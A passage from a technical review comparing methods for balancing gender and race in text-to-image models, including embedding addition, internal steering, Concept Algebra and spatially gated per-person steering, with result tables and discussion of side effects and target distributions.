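| Components | Gap on neutral prompts | Men shown when the prompt says "male" | Women shown when the prompt says "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 0.165 | 88% | 98% |
| Clearing and adding | 0.095 | 73% | 89% |
| Gate, clearing and adding | 0.051 | 99.5% | 99% |

On this model, adding alone gave a gap of 0.165, almost the same as the 0.167 from weak guidance, so moving the addition from the text condition into the cross-attention layers was not enough to improve the balance. The balance improved when the method also used clearing and the gate.

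The gate is clearly needed to preserve a gender that the user specified. Without it, clearing deletes that gender, and the random draw may replace it with the other one. It is less clear why the gate also improved the balance on neutral prompts, since it can only switch the intervention off. With 1,000 images per occupation, the improvement is too large to be sampling noise. Perhaps the images left unchanged happened to offset a difference in success rate between the male and female vectors.

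Unexpectedly, the gender balance also improved when the method steered several attributes at once. When Gaintseva and colleagues balanced gender, race, age and body type together, the gender gap was 0.012 on SDXL and 0.009 on SANA, well below the gaps from steering gender alone. But the race gap was larger than when they steered race alone, rising from 0.042 to 0.047 on SDXL and from 0.039 to 0.111 on SANA.

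### Steering a few layers of newer models

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers, so EquiSteer would need changes to work on them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed *FAIRFLOW* for these models. To find which layers affect gender, they generated two images from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed only in a demographic word. They then copied one layer's image features from the second run into the first and checked how much more the first image resembled the second. Only a few layers had a large effect, including layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev.

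FairFlow trains a vector for each of these layers and adds it early in denoising. Training was essential in the paper's tests. On Stable Diffusion 3, the plain difference between two prompts' features left the balance no better than in the unmodified model. It also hardly changed the image quality scores, so it may have been too weak, and its direction was not necessarily wrong.

The same experiments compare removing a vector, adding one and steering inside the model on the same models, which is rare. Chen and colleagues used prompts for 100 occupations with six images each. Their fairness score for gender is twice the share of the less common gender, so halving the score gives that share.

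| Method | Less common gender, FLUX.1-dev | Less common gender, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4% | 6% |
| FairImagen (projection) | 12% | 9% |
| Weak guidance (adding to the text condition) | 24% | 15% |
| FairFlow (internal steering) | 30% | 30% |

Injecting gendered embeddings worked better than projection on both models, and trained internal steering worked better than either. If the researchers calculated the score for each occupation and then averaged, a score of 30% is close to the practical maximum, because choosing the gender in each of six images by a fair coin toss would give the less common gender an average share of only 34%.

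Chen and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, including their own. They also argue that editing text misses bias that forms in the image network. On Stable Diffusion 3, the internal text features of neutral prompts moved towards the stereotyped gender early in generation, apparently because joint attention lets the developing image influence them. Steering only the image features moved the text features back, which is good evidence of that influence.

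### Editing the predicted noise

Concept Algebra, a 2023 method by Wang, Gui and colleagues, intervenes at the network's output. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise for the user's prompt and for prompts that differ in gender. The differences between those estimates define a gender subspace, a set of directions in which gender changes the prediction. The method then combines two estimates:

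edited noise = (I − Q) · ε(original prompt) + Q · ε(gendered prompt)

where Q projects onto the gender subspace. If gender is the first coordinate, and the estimates are (5, 2) for "a nurse" and (1, 6) for "a man", the edited estimate is (1, 2). Gender comes from the second prompt and everything else from the first. Like EquiSteer, the method clears a gender component before inserting a new one. But it has to find the gender subspace again as the image changes, which requires extra runs of the network.

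#### Comparison with simple addition

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön compared simple addition with DebiasVL and Concept Algebra on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Each cell gives the gender entropy of DebiasVL or Concept Algebra, followed by its Concept Coherence Score.

| Model and occupation | DebiasVL | Concept Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, firefighter | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.61 |
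| FLUX.1-dev, mechanic | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev, flight attendant | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.59 |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 0.00 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| SD 3.5 Large, firefighter | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| SD 3.5 Large, mechanic | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| SD 3.5 Large, flight attendant | 0.20 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| SD 3.5 Large, nurse | 0.21 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.48 |

Simple addition with gender-only directions produced higher gender entropy than both rival methods in seven of the eight cases. The exception was flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where Concept Algebra did better.

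DebiasVL's results for FLUX.1-dev show that removal can be unpredictable. Firefighters and mechanics ended up split roughly 30/70 by gender, but the nurses were still all one gender. They may all have remained women, or all have become men, as in Wang and Specia's failure cases.

Concept Algebra's results were more even across occupations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where every occupation scored between 0.65 and 0.73, meaning that about 17% to 20% of the people shown were of the less common gender. It also lowered average coherence there from 0.65 to 0.55. On FLUX.1-dev, it made the gender balance among flight attendants worse than the default.

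The comparison favours simple addition, but it isn't conclusive, because Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön reimplemented both of the other methods themselves. Concept Algebra was originally designed for U-Nets that predict noise, whereas FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are transformers that predict velocity. DebiasVL depends heavily on its parameter λ, whose best values for two versions of Stable Diffusion differed by a factor of 10,000. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön don't report the value they used, so a poor choice could account for some of DebiasVL's low scores.

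The measure also favors addition because addition sets a quota for each gender. DebiasVL instead gives every image the same altered condition, so the proportions depend on the model.

### Cost, control and reliability

The methods differ in what they need beforehand and in how an operator can set the mix of men and women.

| Method | What it changes | Preparation | Control over the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
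| Simple addition | Pooled embedding | Ten prompt pairs per direction, text encoder only | A direction drawn for each image |
| DebiasVL | Prompt embedding | Prompt pairs and a choice of λ | None directly |
| EmbEdit | Input vector of one word | A separate optimisation for each occupation | None directly |
| DebFilter | Token vector of the occupation | Runs of the image network for a few occupations | Proportion of images altered |
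| EquiSteer | Cross-attention outputs | 126 prompt pairs, with calibration for each model | A gender drawn for each image |
| FairFlow | Image features in a few layers | A search for layers, then training | How often each vector is applied |
| Concept Algebra | Noise estimate | Prompts that define the gender subspace | A target prompt for each image |

Most of these methods add little time to image generation. Chen and colleagues measured 0.06 extra seconds per image for FairFlow on Stable Diffusion 3, 0.17 for weak guidance and 3.2 for FairImagen. FairImagen's delay probably comes from its software, since applying a ready-made projection takes only one matrix multiplication. Simple addition also takes almost no extra time, and it is the easiest to prepare. It needs only a model that accepts a pooled embedding, with no access to the image network's layers.

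The methods also differ in what they can control besides the overall gender proportions. EquiSteer is the only one that automatically checks whether a prompt already states a gender, and its ablation shows how many such requests a method can override without that check. An operator who uses simple addition would have to screen prompts separately. DebFilter edits individual words, so it can give two people in a picture different genders, whereas changing a pooled embedding affects everyone in the picture.

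The average gaps come from different models, occupations, classifiers and scales, so we can't use them to rank the methods by reliability. Comparisons on the same models support narrower conclusions. Projection did worse than adding gendered embeddings in Chen and colleagues' tests, and worse than simple addition in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's. Internal steering did better than weak guidance on four models, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it had an advantage only with the clearing step. Neither Gaintseva and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested addition to the pooled embedding alone, so we don't know whether internal steering would also beat that simpler method.

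## What else changes when gender is steered?

Steering gender can also make the person look younger, or change their skin colour, uniform or background. Researchers call this link between attributes entanglement. When a prompt describes several people, a single direction pushes them all towards the same gender.

### Where entanglement comes from

The examples used to estimate a gender direction are one source of unintended changes. If they are ordinary photo captions, and the ones about women mention kitchens more often, the direction will point partly towards kitchens. Matched prompts, which differ only in gender, avoid this problem, but they don't remove associations inside the text encoder, which may place "female" closer than "male" to some ages or clothes.

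The image network can also cause changes other than gender, and a better estimate of the direction would not prevent them. Even a direction that contained only gender could change a person's clothes, because the network has learned from its training pictures what women and men tend to wear.

Current models strongly associate some activities with one gender. Across the five open models that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the average female share was about 88% for prompts about baby care and 83% for shopping, but 8% for car maintenance and 3% for mowing. These figures measure which gender the models draw in a given setting. The same associations could plausibly also affect which setting they draw when gender is steered. Chakraborty and colleagues' audit found that pose and apparent age differed when only the gender word changed.

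Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, give an example of a side effect worse than a change of scenery. They applied earlier methods for varying race to the prompt "face of successful man with his house". The methods made the pictures more racially diverse, but they also changed the houses and gave some racial groups poorer or more dilapidated ones, which introduced a new stereotype.

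Their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, tries to confine the edit to the person. It adds the value vectors of a phrase such as "a female person" to those that cross-attention averages, and a small trained network decides how much weight they receive at each image position. The training has three goals:

- If the prompt describes a man but the training picture shows a woman, the network should restore the woman inside an outline of her body.
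- It should put no weight on "female" outside that outline.
- If the prompt already describes a woman, it should put no weight on "female" anywhere.

The method needs the outlines only during training. They separate a person from the background, but the person's clothes, age and posture show inside the outline, so the method can still change them along with gender.

*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022) found that adding phrases to prompts changed the gender diversity score even when the phrases were irrelevant to gender. A test of entanglement therefore needs a control, such as adding an unrelated direction of the same length, to show which side effects are specific to gender.

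### What race entropy can show

Race entropy is a partial check for other changes, because a direction that changes only gender should leave it roughly unchanged. With gender-only directions on FLUX.1-dev, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that race entropy fell from 0.17 to 0.08 for firefighters and rose from 0.08 to 0.22 for mechanics.

These changes involve very few people. In 100 pictures, a race entropy of 0.17 means about five people are outside the largest racial group, 0.08 means about two, and 0.22 means between six and nine, depending on how many groups those people belong to. Chance could easily produce the drop for firefighters, and it would produce a change as large as the one for mechanics between 6% and 30% of the time.

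Race entropy showed no consistent pattern across the two models and four occupations. It rose in three of the eight comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. This is no clear evidence that the gender directions change race, but only large effects can be detected with samples of 100. For example, if 5% of people were outside the largest racial group before steering, that share would have to reach about 17% for a standard test to detect the change four times out of five.

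Race entropy can also miss changes in the race of the people pictured. It would not change if one racial majority replaced another of the same size. It also combines the male-steered and female-steered pictures. Suppose that of 50 female and 50 male firefighters, 10 are black and the rest are white. The score is the same whether five women and five men are black, or ten women and no men. An entangled female direction could produce the second pattern, but only separate counts for each direction would reveal it.

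The experiment has no equivalent score for age, clothing, posture or setting. The Concept Coherence Score measures whether the person still looks like a mechanic, so changing overalls to a clean shirt might lower it, but changing the person's age probably would not.

### Several people in one picture

Because the pooled embedding affects the whole image equally, adding the female direction to "a group of nurses" steers every nurse towards female. If an operator picks the direction at random for each picture and steering always works, half the pictures will show only women and the other half only men.

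Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön address this problem in their later paper with Spatially Gated Steering, which gives each person a separate direction. They apply the method to FLUX.1-dev.

1. The model runs the first four of 21 denoising steps as usual.
2. A small network then finds the people from the model's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each image position draws on every other position. Positions that belong to the same person tend to be linked. The network outputs a 32-by-32 mask for each person.
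3. The program assigns each person one of eight combinations of gender and race at random. The operator can choose the combinations instead.
4. For each of the next six steps, the image network makes one ordinary prediction and one extra prediction per person, with that person's direction added to the pooled embedding.
5. The program applies the difference between the steered and ordinary predictions only inside that person's mask.
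6. The model finishes the picture without steering.

Step 5 follows the formula

v_final = v_base + λ · Σᵢ Mᵢ · (vᵢ − v_base)

where v_base is the ordinary prediction, vᵢ is the prediction steered for person i, and Mᵢ is 1 inside that person's mask and 0 elsewhere. The multiplier λ is 4. If the ordinary prediction at some position is 1.0 and the steered one is 1.1, the result is 1.0 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 inside the mask and 1.0 outside it.

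The network that finds people is small, with 1.2 million parameters. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön trained it on 1,440 generated pictures of two to five people, using masks from SAM2, an existing image-segmentation model, as the correct answers.

The edit changes more of the background when it starts earlier. Starting after two steps instead of four raised gender accuracy from 76% to 78%, but lowered the background preservation score from 0.90 to 0.76 because the early masks were unreliable. Starting after six steps raised the background score to 0.96, but only 65% of people showed the assigned gender.

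#### Two kinds of balance

The researchers measure variety within a picture and balance across pictures separately. The variety measure is the entropy of the eight gender–race groups among the people in a picture, rescaled to equal 1 when everyone belongs to a different group. A picture of three people scores 0.58 if two share a group and 0 if all three do.

The second measure, the deviation ratio, compares the overall shares with an even split. It is 0 for perfect balance and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. For gender, a ratio of 0.5 means a 75/25 split.

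They tested 30 occupations with five prompt wordings, groups of two to four people and ten starting noises, which gave 4,500 pictures per method on each model. The comparison included simple addition and three other methods that they adapted to these models. FairImagen projects the pooled embedding, SDID adds a learned offset to the image features, and RespoDiff alters those features with two trained modules. Each cell below lists variety within pictures, then the deviation ratios for race and gender.

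| Method | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.524 / 0.748 / 0.608 | 0.549 / 0.615 / 0.367 |
| Simple addition | 0.285 / 0.079 / 0.434 | 0.319 / 0.069 / 0.303 |
| SDID | 0.515 / 0.797 / 0.593 | 0.573 / 0.628 / 0.456 |
| RespoDiff | 0.540 / 0.737 / 0.624 | 0.575 / 0.584 / 0.458 |
| FairImagen | 0.534 / 0.744 / 0.574 | 0.539 / 0.385 / 0.293 |
| Spatially Gated Steering | 0.794 / 0.299 / 0.504 | 0.832 / 0.306 / 0.233 |

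Simple addition made people within a picture more alike than they were in the unmodified models' pictures, while improving the overall balance of race and gender. The increased likeness is strong evidence for the predicted side effect. Simple addition also reduced the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 0.321 to 0.236 on FLUX.1-dev, but barely changed it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

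Spatially Gated Steering produced by far the most variety within pictures. Even if it always succeeded, its average score would be about 0.85, because it independently assigns each person one of eight groups at random, and two people sometimes get the same one. Its scores of 0.794 and 0.832 are close to this practical maximum. It achieved the best overall gender balance of any method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but simple addition did better on FLUX.1-dev.

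In a blind comparison, 65 participants judged the new method's images more diverse than those of each alternative 88% to 90% of the time. They preferred its images overall 76% of the time against simple addition, but only 47% of the time against the unmodified model, which is statistically a tie.

#### Are the balance scores right?

The gender deviation ratios may not measure what the researchers intended. The researchers describe counting every face, which should give roughly 450 labels per occupation. But all the published gender ratios for individual occupations are multiples of 1/75, as they would be with only 150 labels, one per picture.

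A separate test on 445 pictures also suggests a problem. In that test, 81% of people showed their assigned gender. If the program assigned each gender half the time, the less common gender should make up at least 31% of the people and the ratio should be at most 0.38, but it is 0.504 for the same model in the main table. If the software did use one label per picture, it would describe uniform groups fairly well but lose information about mixed ones, which would put Spatially Gated Steering at a disadvantage.

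Opposite skews can also cancel out in the pooled ratios. When the ratios for the 30 occupations on FLUX.1-dev are averaged instead, the improvement is larger, from 0.71 to 0.53. Five occupations became less balanced: lawyer, accountant, counsellor, assistant and cleaner. The ratio for CEOs stayed at 0.987, although the variety within their pictures rose from 0.385 to 0.793.

#### Costs and failures

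On FLUX.1-dev, steering each person's gender adds six runs of the image network. Generating a picture took 7.8 seconds without steering, 12.3 seconds with two people steered and 16.8 seconds with four. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the most accurate tested setting applies steering in 20 of 28 steps, which would add 20 runs per person.

In the test on 445 pictures, gender accuracy fell from 90% with two people to 72% with four. Replacing the method's masks with SAM2 masks from the finished, unsteered pictures raised the four-person accuracy to 76%, so poor masks explain only part of the decline. With two people, the method's own masks worked better than the SAM2 masks.

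The method also steers people whose gender the user has specified. Its developers acknowledge that a request for "four male doctors" can produce women. They suggest adding a program that reads the prompt and turns off steering when necessary.

### When the prompt already determines gender

The algebra from earlier shows what simple addition does to a stated gender. Let N be the average neutral embedding, s what "male" and "female" both add, and g what distinguishes them. The average male embedding is then N + s − g, and the unscaled female direction is s + g. With α = 1, their sum is

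(N + s − g) + (s + g) = N + 2s

Adding the female direction to a prompt that says "male" cancels the gender difference and doubles the shared part. In FLUX.1-dev, the T5 token vectors still contain the word "male", so the image network receives conflicting information. Adding the male direction instead gives N + 2s − 2g, which exaggerates maleness. An operator who draws directions at random would therefore weaken the user's request in about half the pictures. EquiSteer's gate is meant to prevent this by detecting a stated gender.

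Some prompts determine gender without using "male" or "female". "Actress" does so by its meaning, and "pope" by Church rules. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark to test such cases. It has 20 prompts with no fixed gender or race, 20 with a fixed gender and 20 with a fixed race.

The benchmark scores wrong and missing demographic labels separately. Precision measures what share of the labels found in the pictures are correct, and recall measures what share of the expected labels appear. If pictures of popes include men and women, one of the two gender labels is wrong and precision is 50%. If pictures of farmers include only men, one of the two expected labels is missing and recall is 50%.

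In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5, random steering towards "male" or "female" had lower precision than two methods that first asked a language model which attributes the prompt left open, because random steering also changed people whose gender was fixed. Rewriting the prompt with the language model's answer gave the best precision and recall. The comparison tested guidance during denoising, not addition to a pooled embedding, but any shift applied regardless of the prompt has the same problem.

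Google suspended image generation in Gemini in February 2024 because of this problem, after the system produced female popes and racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) describes the narrower aim of varying people's appearance "within the requirements of a user prompt".

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how prompting for gender diversity affects the accuracy of pictures of historical events. They requested pictures of participants with and without a phrase stating that people could have that role "irrespective of their genders". For DALL-E 3, the phrase reduced accuracy about which genders were present from 78.4% to 69.7%. The average number of genders in a picture exceeded the historical number by 0.10 without the phrase and by 0.42 with it. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, accuracy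 fell only from 71.8% to 70.7%. The study also tested a second phrase, but the gender results published for that phrase are identical for both models to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Retrieving facts from Wikipedia and adding them to the prompt largely solved the problem for DALL-E 3, raising accuracy to 79.3% and reducing the excess to 0.02. A similar check could decide whether to add a gender direction. A simple search for gender words would catch "male nurse" but miss "pope".

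### Treating gender as two categories

The vectors and classifiers in these experiments generally represent only two visible gender categories, so they leave out non-binary people and place ambiguous faces in one of the two. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) acknowledges that excluding non-binary people can marginalise them further.

Researchers mostly defend the restriction on practical grounds. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön point to a lack of suitable datasets and classifiers. Girrbach and colleagues add that current models do not generate features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender. They also consider it more acceptable to label generated people by appearance than to label real people that way, because no real person can be misidentified.

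These are good reasons for not reporting a non-binary share, but a two-way split is still incomplete. If gender entropy had three equally weighted categories, a population of half men and half women would score 0.63 instead of 1. The score depends heavily on the categories chosen in advance, though an equal three-way split isn't necessarily the right goal.

Adding a "non-binary" direction would not be a simple solution, because non-binary people have no common appearance. A vector that made them recognisable to a classifier would probably encode a stereotype. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) reports fragile results when using the term with Stable Diffusion, but the settings it compared used "non-binary person" only as something to steer away from, so they are poor evidence of what the model would draw if asked for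 one.

### Which split should an operator aim for?

Equal shares of men and women are the most common target. The best argument for them is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favour either gender. Equal shares also require no labour statistics, work for prompts such as "a friendly person", and avoid repeating the effects of past discrimination.

Equal shares still involve a judgement, because someone has to choose the categories. For race, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön aim for 25% in each of four groups, while Gaintseva and colleagues aim for 20% in each of five. When pictures contain several people, the operator must also decide whether to balance gender within each picture or across the whole set. If each of four people has an independent, equal chance of being male or female, one picture in eight will, on average, show only one gender.

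Matching the workforce's gender shares makes more sense when a picture is supposed to inform. Readers of a report on nursing may take its illustrations as evidence of who does the job, and an even split would mislead them if most nurses were women. But it is hard to choose which country and year to match, and to decide whether to reproduce an imbalance that discrimination may have caused.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) shows that using statistics does not avoid these moral choices. Its system asks a language model for demographic figures, sources and a confidence score, then writes prompts in matching proportions. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis use equal shares of skin tones instead, because they consider arrest records partly a product of policing patterns.

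Deliberately departing from both may also make sense. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues suggest that advertisements could temporarily over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination, or show more of its members in occupations where they are rare to encourage young people to enter them. This target depends on the pictures' purpose, so it is hard to justify as a general default.

An advantage of letting users choose is that they usually know what the picture is for. *DebiasPI* (2025) gives the example of a newsroom editor choosing among varied images of athletes. *FairGen* (2025) lets the definition of fairness depend on the use and lets the operator set any distribution. Nizam and Davis add that once a target is declared, the pictures can be checked against it.

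The main objection to user choice, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge, is that users could choose to exclude a group. A developer still has to choose a default for users who express no preference.

A weak direction limits what an operator can achieve with embedding arithmetic, whatever the target. At the success rates estimated earlier, an operator who wanted 30% men among nurses on FLUX.1-dev would have to apply the male direction to about 41% of the pictures. For flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the operator could not reach even 20% men at the tested strength.
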